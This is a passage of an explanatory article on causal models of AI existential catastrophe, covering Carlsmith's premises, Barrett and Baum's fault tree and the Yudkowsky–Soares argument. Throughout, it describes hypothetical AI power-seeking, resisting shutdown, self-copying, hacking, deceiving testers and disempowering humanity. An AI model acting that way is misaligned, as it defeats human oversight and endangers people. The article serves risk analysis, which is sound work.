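# Simple causal models of how artificial superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe

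## What a simple causal model of AI catastrophe contains

A simple causal model of AI catastrophe is a short list of events that would lead, one after another, from the building of artificial superintelligence to the end of humanity or the lasting ruin of its prospects. Artificial superintelligence means an AI system, or a collection of them, that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet. The shortest model in common use has three links, a link being one step that has its own probability, given the steps before it:

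1. Someone builds artificial superintelligence.
2. The system pursues objectives that its developers did not intend.
3. People lose control of it and never get control back.

The argument is familiar in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, traces a version of it through 14 chains of argument from 12 speakers. This version has more detail between the second and third links. In it, the system pursues self-preservation and resources as means to its ends, most possible goals leave no place for humans, and the system pushes humanity aside.

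A simple causal model covers one route to disaster and gives the probability of that route. Many people instead give a single number, often called p(doom), for "probability of doom". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites estimates of above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of the field, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The two figures are hard to compare because Amodei's covers anything going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", including through failures by people, organisations and states as well as by the AI itself. Nor can a reader tell from the numbers which step the two men disagree about.

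Two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% may have very different reasons. One doubts that anyone will build superintelligence this century, while the other expects it within a few years but thinks engineers will get its objectives right. Evidence that objectives are hard to control should raise the second person's estimate much more than the first's. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts numbers on the steps of his argument partly because a phrase like "significant risk" communicates less and makes productive disagreement harder. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, left the numbers out because they thought them too uncertain. They thought the structure alone could still help people find the main points of uncertainty, pick early events to watch for, and see where an intervention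 could break the sequence.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the danger seriously but calls the "probability of doom" badly misleading, since the outcome depends on choices that people can still make. He had grown tired of hearing employees of AI companies use the term fatalistically. His objection applies less to a causal model than to a single probability, because people's choices can affect each link in the model. But even an estimate for one link, such as a 40% chance of misaligned objectives, still depends on a guess about how hard people will try to avoid them. For now, these models are more useful for organising arguments than for guiding policy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, finds existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk difficult to use directly for ranking safety measures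 or setting risk thresholds.

### What the terms mean

Definitions of superintelligence vary in how much they require. Barrett and Baum require an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Carlsmith requires systems that beat the best humans only at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, but they must also make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans. A less demanding definition makes the first link more likely, but it may make the third less likely because people have a better chance of restraining a weaker system. It is therefore a mistake to combine one author's probability for the first link with another's for the third.

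An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss could take the form of permanent disempowerment, in which nearly all humans lose meaningful influence over what happens to them and to civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish disempowerment from extinction and point out that people might live on after it, even in prosperity. They also list irreversible collapse of civilisation as a separate endpoint. Extinction is the harder claim to support because humans live in many different places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts it must explain why no group would adapt and survive. A prediction of disempowerment instead requires an explanation of why people could never regain their influence. An author's probability of existential catastrophe can't be lower than their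 probability of extinction, and readers who confuse the two will see disagreements that don't exist.

Researchers also dispute whether disempowerment is itself a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume for their paper, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not catastrophic in itself, so the superintelligence must then use its advantage to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith treats the step from disempowerment to catastrophe as a separate premise, which he thinks is very likely to hold. The three-link model omits this step and treats permanent loss of control as the catastrophe.

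A misaligned objective is a goal that an AI system pursues but its developers did not intend. Incompetence can also cause unintended behaviour. In Carlsmith's example, a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, even though its objective is the one its designers intended. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. He concedes that he has no rigorous way to distinguish them in every case.

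Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. It can be temporary, and if engineers regain control after a week, the result may be a terrible accident, but it isn't an existential catastrophe. The third link in the chain therefore requires both that people lose control and that every attempt to regain it fails.

### Two ideas behind most models

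The first idea is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can be pictured as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a planner can apply that skill to counting grains of sand as well as to curing disease. He compares the thesis with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, a machine could learn every fact about what is good and remain unmoved. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if moral knowledge does motivate whoever fully grasps it, a machine might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp it. He also admits exceptions,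 such as a very simple system that has no room for complicated goals. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and particular goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. The thesis therefore undercuts the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be benevolent, but it doesn't provide a probability for the second link.

The other idea, instrumental convergence, is that most goals give an agent reasons to gain power. Omohundro made the early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument to the example of a chess robot.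 A machine that is switched off plays no chess, so a machine whose goal is good chess has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a fear of death. Bostrom credits Omohundro's work as pioneering and gives the idea its standard form, in which certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom allows that an agent without easy means of expansion, or one among rivals of similar strength, may find that acquiring resources isn't worthwhile. Carlsmith calls the thesis an empirical claim about advanced planning systems that could be false of the systems people actually build.

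The second idea, power-seeking, connects the second link to the third. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because its objectives are faulty, supplies one town and neglects another in certain storms. This AI is misaligned and could kill people, but it doesn't threaten humanity's long-term future, because it doesn't try to keep control of the grid when engineers step in. A power-seeking AI would compete with them for control. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi. It cooperates with people while cooperation yields more digits, and stops once it expects to get more without them. On this account, good behaviour while a system is weak is poor evidence of good behaviour later.

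### Multiplying the links

Call the three links A, B and C. The probability that all of them happen follows from the chain rule of probability theory:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose someone estimates the chance of superintelligence this century at 0.8, the chance that its objectives are misaligned if it is built at 0.4, and the chance of permanent loss of control if both happen at 0.3. The chance of all three is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.096, or 9.6%. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic.

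The rule holds whether or not the links are independent, but only if the forecaster judges each factor given that the earlier links have already come true. For the second factor, this means picturing developers who have just built a superintelligence, rather than present-day chatbots. Those developers will have had extra years of safety research and may be racing rivals. For the third, it means assuming that they have already failed to get the objectives right. That failure is evidence of poor testing or too little caution, so it should raise the estimate that they will also fail to contain the superintelligence.

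A forecaster who forgets to condition on the earlier links can get a badly wrong answer. Suppose the numbers are the same and an aligned superintelligence would permanently escape control only 2% of the time. The chance of losing control of a superintelligence, before anyone knows whether it is aligned, is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.132. Someone who uses that figure for the third link gets 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.132, or about 4.2%, which is less than half the correct answer. The mistake is easy to make because 13.2% is the right answer to a slightly different question. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of imagining earlier steps as already true as one of the known hazards of arguments like his.

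### More than one route

The 9.6% covers only one route to catastrophe. People might also lose their influence in other ways, such as by gradually handing over decisions to AI systems that fall well short of superintelligence. If we give that route a 5% chance and assume for simplicity that it is independent of the first, the probability of avoiding both is 0.904 × 0.95 = 0.859. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is therefore 14.1%.

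The 14.1% total assumes that the two routes are independent. Real routes probably share causes, such as reckless competition between developers, which would make the total somewhat lower. If the second route occurred only in worlds where the first did too, the total would be 9.6%. If the two could never both occur, it would be 14.6%.

The three-link chain is a conjunctive model, in which the outcome happens only if every listed condition holds. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, explains that the probability of the outcome can't be higher than that of any single condition in a conjunctive model, or lower than that of any single condition in a disjunctive one. The entry classes Carlsmith's argument as conjunctive and that of Nate Soares, another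 writer on AI risk, as disjunctive. It adds that both types simplify, because a real disaster might need two conditions together or a third on its own. The toy example combines both types, since making misaligned objectives impossible would reduce the chain's probability to zero but leave the other 5%.

Engineers use fault trees to show how causes combine to produce a disaster, for instance in studies of nuclear power plant safety. The disaster sits at the top, and its causes branch out below through AND gates, which need every input, and OR gates, which need only one. Barrett and Baum apply this method to superintelligence. Near the top of their tree, six conditions must all hold, including that containment fails and that nothing deters the system from acting unsafely.

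The choice between the two types also determines whether people who predict catastrophe or people who predict survival have more to explain. One broken link is enough for survival if catastrophe needs every link, but people must avoid every failure if any one of them is enough for catastrophe. Carlsmith adds that a probability built from a list of premises is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe it describes, since that catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

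Writers hold four main positions. Some think catastrophe requires a chain of separate, uncertain steps, as in Carlsmith's six-premise argument, and multiply the probabilities of the steps to estimate the overall risk. Others expect building superintelligence to lead to catastrophe and think survival would need a special explanation. Sceptics think at least one step is very unlikely, and some reject instrumental convergence. A fourth group argues that catastrophe doesn't require a single takeover, because humanity could lose control of its future through many smaller failures or a slow transfer of influence to AI.

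## The view that catastrophe needs a chain of separate steps

Some people who take the danger of superintelligence seriously think it would end in catastrophe only if several uncertain steps all happened. They can argue about each step on its own evidence, and someone can accept most of the steps and still put the total risk fairly low. Barrett and Baum drew the steps as a diagram in 2016. Carlsmith set out his own version as six premises in 2021 and gave each a probability.

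### A fault tree with six conditions

Barrett and Baum start from a scenario in which people build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces a more intelligent version of itself, which produces a still more intelligent one, and this takeoff results in one or more superintelligences. A superintelligence then gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

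To turn a story like this into a fault tree, an analyst starts with the disaster and asks what would be enough to cause it. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause, until the events at the bottom of the tree are simple enough to study one at a time. Each of those events either happens or doesn't, and the AND and OR gates above them determine whether the disaster follows. Given probabilities for the bottom events and a model of how they depend on one another, the analyst can use the same gates to calculate the probability of the disaster.

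In this tree, catastrophe occurs only if a takeoff produces a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage and that superintelligence acts unsafely. Each of these two branches has three conditions, and all six must hold.

On the takeoff branch, self-improvement must be able to produce superintelligence. Some researchers doubt that people could ever build an AI of human-level intelligence, or that such an AI could improve itself to superintelligence. Someone must also build a seed AI, and containment, meaning anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, must fail. Developers might halt the self-improvement early or build restrictions into the system, other AIs might police it, or people might enhance their own abilities enough to keep up.

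On the other branch, catastrophe requires that humans fail to give the AI safe goals, whether or not they try, and that the AI does not make its own goals safe. Some writers expect sufficiently intelligent minds to become cooperative for game-theoretic reasons, while others, including Omohundro, expect catastrophe unless designers work hard to prevent it. Finally, deterrence must fail, meaning that nothing convinces the superintelligence that an attack would be against its own interests. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a system that already had a decisive advantage.

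The six conditions in the diagram are unequal obstacles to catastrophe. If Bostrom is right about deterrence, that condition holds whenever the others do, so it does nothing to lower the risk. Whether self-improvement can produce superintelligence is a fact that no safety measure will change. The number of conditions therefore doesn't show that catastrophe must be improbable.

The tree contains only true-or-false variables. Barrett and Baum left the numbers to later work, which they thought worth doing carefully, and meant the diagram to guide discussion and safety measures in the meantime. The tree covers only AI that improves itself, which is narrower than its title might suggest. It does not cover an AI that became dangerous through ordinary progress by human engineers at a company.

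### Systems that plan and understand power

Carlsmith's chain doesn't depend on self-improvement, a sudden jump in abilities, or one system coming to dominate the world. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. He asked about the period up to 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true.

Carlsmith's argument is about systems with three properties, and many smaller programs working together can count as one system. One of the properties is advanced capability, which means beating the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power. Carlsmith deliberately set this threshold low, and he warns that some systems above it might not be very threatening even in aggregate.

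Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. One example is MuZero, a program that learns how a game works and uses that knowledge to plan its moves. A thermostat doesn't plan in this sense. A language model that merely writes a business plan on request doesn't either, because it isn't choosing its words to advance an objective.

The third property, strategic awareness, requires a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A system with this property could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off, about as well as a human could, and it would use those predictions in its planning. AlphaGo plans very well at Go but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board.

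Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The argument about power-seeking depends on the last two properties, because a system can pursue power as a means to something else only if it makes plans and can see that power would help. He lists vague ideas about planning and agency among the most likely ways his argument could mislead. The systems that companies build might plan in a weak sense of the word, but the prediction of power-seeking requires a stronger sense.

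### The six premises

Carlsmith gives a 65% probability that it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems by 2070. He spends little time on this estimate and relies on other forecasts. A model by Ajeya Cotra, which takes the human brain as a reference point and extrapolates trends in machine learning, gave more than 65% to "transformative" AI by 2070. The forecasting site Metaculus showed a median of 54% for machines matching human intelligence by 2040. AI researchers surveyed a few years earlier gave median answers for 2066 ranging from 3% to over 50%, depending on the exact question. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but anything under 10% struck him as "weirdly confident". He made the estimate in April 2021, when GPT-3 was his standard example of a language model.

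He gives an 80% probability that, if such systems are feasible, there will be **strong incentives** to build them. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the only cheap wood burns easily, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer asked for one. His main reason is that planning is useful for tasks like running a company or an experiment, which require choosing actions for their likely results in complicated and unfamiliar circumstances. Training a general planner may also turn out to be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, and a system trained for something else, such as predicting text, might learn to plan without its developers intending it.

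The remaining 20% reflects people's poor record of predicting which abilities a machine will need for a task. They often wrongly assume that it will need the ones humans use. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed with very little understanding of the world, though one might have expected driving to require a broad understanding. Companies might therefore automate most work with narrow programs. Carlsmith imagines a chief executive's job split among one program that forecasts earnings, another that proposes plans and a third that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. But together these programs might plan and understand power as well as any single system would, so dividing up the work offers less protection than it first appears.

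The **alignment difficulty** premise (40%) is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Because the premise is about relative difficulty, it could be false even if safe systems were hard to build, as long as the unsafe ones were plainly useless.

One argument for it is that developers often train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want. When researchers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure might not be enough, because training selects systems that perform well without directly controlling why they do. Suppose every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit. A system that learns to look for green arrows will do as well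 in training as one that learns to look for exits, but if the arrow is later moved, it will go to the arrow instead of the exit.

Testing may not reveal the problem. In a case Carlsmith cites, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too fast, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause their replication until it was over. The case shows that selection can produce something like deception, but because it involved simulated evolution of very simple organisms, it doesn't show how often training will produce deception in advanced AI.

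Carlsmith nevertheless puts this premise below even odds. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, whatever physically possible input it received. But the premise only concerns the inputs a system will actually receive, and developers have some control over those. They can also build specialised systems, give them short-term objectives, monitor them closely, and penalise any power-seeking they observe in training. He thinks such penalties might help a lot. Even if all of this fails, a misaligned system must still look good enough for someone to deploy it, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many misaligned systems unless they successfully deceive their testers.

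**High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. Hurricane Katrina cost about a sixth of that, and Carlsmith puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at roughly $770 billion.

To explain why anyone would deploy such a system, he compares the situation to scientists breeding chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people. The chimps will produce vaccine designs, cancer cures and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would take power if it got them more food. In a pandemic, or in a race against a rival, somebody would use them anyway. Once careless developers do so, careful ones come under pressure to follow. The developer also collects the profit while the rest of the world bears most of the risk.

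On the other hand, there would probably be smaller incidents first, and people might respond to them. The systems might have limited abilities or only short-term objectives. Companies also have good reasons to avoid enormous mistakes. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, for example, led to about $20 billion in direct costs, besides cancelled orders. Carlsmith still puts the probability of this premise above 50% because he is pessimistic about international coordination, and because the premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, including that attractive but misaligned systems are much easier to build than safe ones.

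The disempowerment step, assigned a probability of 40%, is that the systems' combined power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Misaligned systems might copy themselves, hack into computers, earn or steal money, pay or persuade people to work for them, and take over automated factories or weapons. Several systems could together disempower humanity without any one of them ruling the world.

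Warning shots might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they won't detect. More capable systems also get caught less often, so visible incidents could become rarer while the problem gets worse. Carlsmith points to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem remains unsolved. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

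AI systems that seek power would also face many obstacles to getting it. They would need computing power, and perhaps laboratories and human workers, all of which are hard to hide. People would have better defensive technology than in 2021, including other AI systems. Governments could recall products, pass laws and sign treaties after a disaster. They have sometimes held back technologies that looked attractive. Nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the US, and societies have largely avoided human cloning. Carlsmith thinks a world with trillion-dollar AI failures is already in a dire position, but he doesn't think its defeat is certain.

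Carlsmith gives a 95% probability to the premise that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Someone who denies it would have to expect the AI systems to create a fairly good future on their own. One hope is that sufficiently intelligent minds converge on the right values. Carlsmith replies that if you program a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it see that it ought to win. He finds it harder to judge whether intelligent agents would converge on cooperation for reasons of game theory. He mentions but doesn't examine the hopes that the AI systems would be conscious and happy, or would share some human values. He also thinks that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, if people chose it knowingly. He says he hadn't thought very much about this premise, which makes the highest probability in the chain one of the least examined.

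### Why difficulty, deployment and success are separate

Carlsmith identifies two points at which AI systems could be hard to align and still not disempower us. One is the decision to deploy them. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, most people would stop flying, and there would be few crashes. Likewise, if they couldn't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he would expect a shortage of profitable robots rather than a large number of dead cats. The danger comes from systems that are useful and seem well behaved until people have given them influence.

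The chain can also break after a system starts seeking power, because the system may fail. A lab might notice that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and quickly shut the AI down. An AI that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is much harder to contain, but people might still manage it.

Separating these steps matters because each calls for different evidence. We can learn about the difficulty of alignment from experiments on training. Deployment depends more on what companies stand to gain, how much they fear liability, and whether they trust their own tests. The chance of stopping a system that has begun to seek power depends on computer security, the speed of progress, and how governments behave after an accident. A researcher could therefore know a great deal about alignment but be no better than anyone else at judging whether such a system would be stopped.

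The division isn't exact. A system might break out of a laboratory before anyone decides to release it, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment. If that system never looked attractive to deploy, the catastrophe it caused wouldn't fit his premises. The fault tree covers this case more easily, because a self-improving seed AI doesn't need anyone to release it.

### From six judgements to 5%

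Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive, unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
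| Power-seeking disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The running products imply a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI will cause trillion-dollar damage by 2070. On these numbers, a disaster of that scale would probably not lead to existential catastrophe, since the cases where it doesn't account for 8.4 of the 13.5 percentage points.

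Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. He leaves out other dangers, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people. He places little weight on the exact total. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

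As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises. He again gave 65% to feasibility, then 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to the deployed systems causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%. Strictly, it should be at least the 5.1% from the six-premise version, because the shorter version drops the requirement for strong incentives and so covers every scenario the longer one does. The gap is tiny compared with his uncertainty. But he says he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises by then, so the agreement between the two totals is weak evidence that either is right.

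In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Modest increases could explain the rise. Raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and leaving the last alone, gives 10.4%. A change in timelines alone couldn't explain it, because even certainty that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 raises the original product only to 7.9%. If he still accepted the structure of the argument, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one other premise, or given more weight to scenarios outside the argument.

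### What a chain makes visible

Writing out a chain like this is most useful for showing people where they disagree. Suppose one reader accepts all of Carlsmith's numbers except the probability of disempowerment, which she puts at 10% because she trusts governments to react well to a trillion-dollar disaster. Another reader changes only the probability of strong incentives, which he cuts to 20% because he thinks narrow tools will do almost all useful work. Both get a total of 1.3%, but they can see from the chain that evidence about the usefulness of planning systems matters much more to him than to her.

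Writing out the steps also makes assumptions explicit. The three-link model introduced at the start goes from building superintelligence to its having the wrong objectives, and leaves out whether anyone would want to build systems that plan, as well as the decision to deploy them. Leaving these steps out might be reasonable, but critics can't challenge a premise that nobody has written down. Carlsmith makes this point in reply to the charge that long chains bias estimates downwards, arguing that a forecast made in one go can hide how many things have to happen.

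A chain can seem more precise than it is, though. Terms such as "much harder" and "strong incentives" have no agreed threshold, so two people may give different numbers because they interpret the claims differently. Carlsmith concedes this, and thinks the overall chance of permanent disempowerment is less ambiguous than some of the steps leading to it. He also worries that detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong in ways their authors didn't consider, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it. He tries to allow for both problems in his probabilities, but the calculation has no separate term for either.

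### What more detail buys

Six premises are still a coarse description, and Barrett and Baum continue their tree for several more layers. The condition "someone builds a seed AI", for instance, splits into alternative designs. One is a complete emulation of a human brain, which requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital network, and running the simulation. Another is an AI of a new design, which could be, for example, a specialist in AI research that is worse than humans at most other things.

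The detail shows where a safety measure would act. Barrett and Baum use a second diagram, called an influence diagram, to connect measures to the events they influence. Boards that review risky research might work well against a partial imitation of the brain, because it could require a large and visible project. They might do much less about intelligence that emerged from a network as entrenched as the internet. Enhancing human abilities could help during a slow takeoff, when people have time to act, but not during a fast one. A six-premise chain produces a single percentage that doesn't show these differences.

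Adding detail to a model can also reveal that nobody knows how its parts combine. The authors list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI: giving it goals that will be safe after takeoff, keeping its goals stable while it improves itself, leaving it open to correction, and a catch-all for other measures. They don't know whether one successful measure would be enough or all four must work, so they label the gate connecting them "AND/OR?".

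That uncertainty can matter more than the failure probabilities of the individual measures. Suppose each of the four measures independently has a 30% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, the protection fails only when all four fail, and the chance of that is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If all four must work, the chance that the protection fails is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Better estimates of the 30% figures would do little to narrow that gap. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate its own probability. With equal probabilities, the overall chance of failure would be about 38%.

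Their treatment of containment shows how easy it is to get a gate wrong. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" the measures for holding a finished superintelligence fail. In the next sentence they write that the AI gains a decisive advantage if it takes off "and" nobody contains it. Only "and" fits their definition, since either safeguard would stop the AI if it worked. If each safeguard had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of losing containment would be 25% with "and" but 75% with "or".

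A model this detailed requires many judgements. For safe goals alone, Barrett and Baum combine three approaches to safety with five ways for each to fail, and then distinguish failures before takeoff from failures during it. This produces 30 events, and encouraging safety research could affect each of them differently. Nobody has data for most of these events, so an analyst would have to guess, and would probably know less about many of them than Carlsmith knew about his six.

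## The view that catastrophe is the expected outcome of building superintelligence

In Carlsmith's account, catastrophe requires six steps, and the failure of any one would prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think instead that survival requires many things to go right, and they expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

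Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make this case for general readers. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their argument starts from a superintelligence that somebody has already built, and it has three links:

1. Training doesn't let developers choose the system's goals, so it ends up with goals they didn't intend.
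2. A superintelligence with other goals has no reason to spare people.
3. People can't win the resulting conflict.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, and so is the book's central sentence, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes. That sentence covers any group that builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to do so. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online material, says that humanity should build superintelligence someday, after learning far more about it. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who defends the book, says MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. Someone who expected such a ban could accept the whole argument and still think catastrophe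 unlikely.

Carlsmith's 5% is the wrong number to compare with the title because it includes his doubts about whether anyone will build the systems he worries about. His original numbers give about 10% if we assume that such systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them. Even that comparison is rough, since his definition includes systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

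The authors don't claim complete certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains that they mean their title as a warning, like one given to a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, but Yudkowsky doesn't endorse a figure.

Harms points out that the argument also does not depend on a fast takeoff. Ten years of steady progress would end as badly as a sudden jump if the resulting system could defeat people and still had the wrong goals. The extra time would help only if people used it to learn how to set the system's goals, or to stop development.

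Training might produce the wrong goals because many different motives can lead to the same behaviour. In an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and would probably pick up a mixture. If it became much smarter and gained more control over its surroundings, it might find better ways to satisfy those preferences than painting barns.

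Carlsmith's maze-solver learned a single stand-in for the real goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to acquire many drives at once. Friendly chatbots don't reassure them, because they think friendly behaviour is how those drives happen to balance at the AI's present level of intelligence and in conditions like those of its training. *Deadly by Default*, a primer by a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, compares this to children who learn to look obedient at home and school and then follow quite different values as adults. An AI could do the same without trying to deceive anyone, because tests constrain only what they measure and many internal designs could pass them.

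In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the argument for this link as the claim that you can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want outside its training context. But this uncertainty doesn't show that the system will want something terrible. *Deadly by Default* tries to close the gap by calling any particular hoped-for goal a very small target in a very large space. That is a good reason for pessimism if training is about equally likely to produce any of the designs that pass the tests, but we can't establish that by counting possible goals. If training instead favours some of those designs, perhaps ones close to the human ideas in its data, the target may be much easier to hit.

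In the second link, an AI could kill people without hating them. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die "as a side effect". According to course notes from Bucknell University, the book argues that a superintelligence would have little reason to keep us as workers or trading partners, because machines could use very little power to produce more than people can. It would also prefer automated infrastructure, because people might switch it off.

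Transformer's *Book Review* objects that the book doesn't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve our aims better. Monkeys may survive because some people care about them a little, or because sparing them requires little sacrifice. So a superintelligence would kill us only if its goals differed from ours and it cared too little about us to give up what sparing us would require. But monkeys have no say over what happens to their forests, so the example gives more reason to doubt extinction than to doubt disempowerment.

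For the third link, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses an analogy with chess. Someone who plays against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can be confident of losing but can't know how, because predicting its moves would take equal skill. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with the factories, weapons and power stations. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog adds that John von Neumann, perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, couldn't have taken over the world, especially if he had no body and was hooked up to a computer.

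Harms agrees that intelligence alone isn't enough. Humans also needed ambition, teamwork, capital and labour to conquer the Earth and build the atom bomb. He sees no reason why AI would lack any of these. Software can copy itself almost instantly and operate machines anywhere in the world. The AIs might not need to fight, because they could outcompete people economically or persuade them to hand over control.

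### Zhang's four steps

In February 2026 the writer Linchuan Zhang tried to set out the simplest case for AI catastrophe. It has four steps and no probabilities:

1. The largest technology companies are building AI that will become better than humans at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world.
3. Developers can't specify what the systems will want or verify what they will do.
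4. This can end very badly.

The first two steps argue that people will build a dangerous kind of system, which the book's title takes as given. Zhang wrote them partly for readers who imagine superintelligence as a very learned chatbot. A superhuman adviser on running a factory would be useful, but he thinks an AI that could run the factory, redesign it and hire the workers would be worth much more. Armies have a similar reason to want drones that can plan and strike without waiting for a slow human.

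His third step is close to the book's claim about goals, but he gives more attention to checking whether the goals are right. He adds that even if developers happened to produce the right goals, they would have no reliable way to confirm it. He grants that training works up to a point, since companies patch behaviour that embarrasses them, but he expects the patches to fail as systems meet situations unlike their training and become more inclined to protect themselves and their goals.

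The last step combines the book's second and third links. Zhang adds that an early superintelligence might attack people to stop them from building a rival. A war between AIs could also kill humanity incidentally, as the first Gulf War killed bats.

Zhang's conclusion is weaker than the book's. He leaves some chance that the companies' patchwork of safety measures will work well enough, so a reader can accept all four steps without thinking disaster nearly certain. But "can end very badly" could mean a 2% risk or a 90% risk, and his steps don't help the reader choose between them.

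### Why Soares puts the risk above 77%

Soares had already put numbers on his view four years before the book. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he used Carlsmith's shorter, three-premise argument:

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that plan and understand power are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
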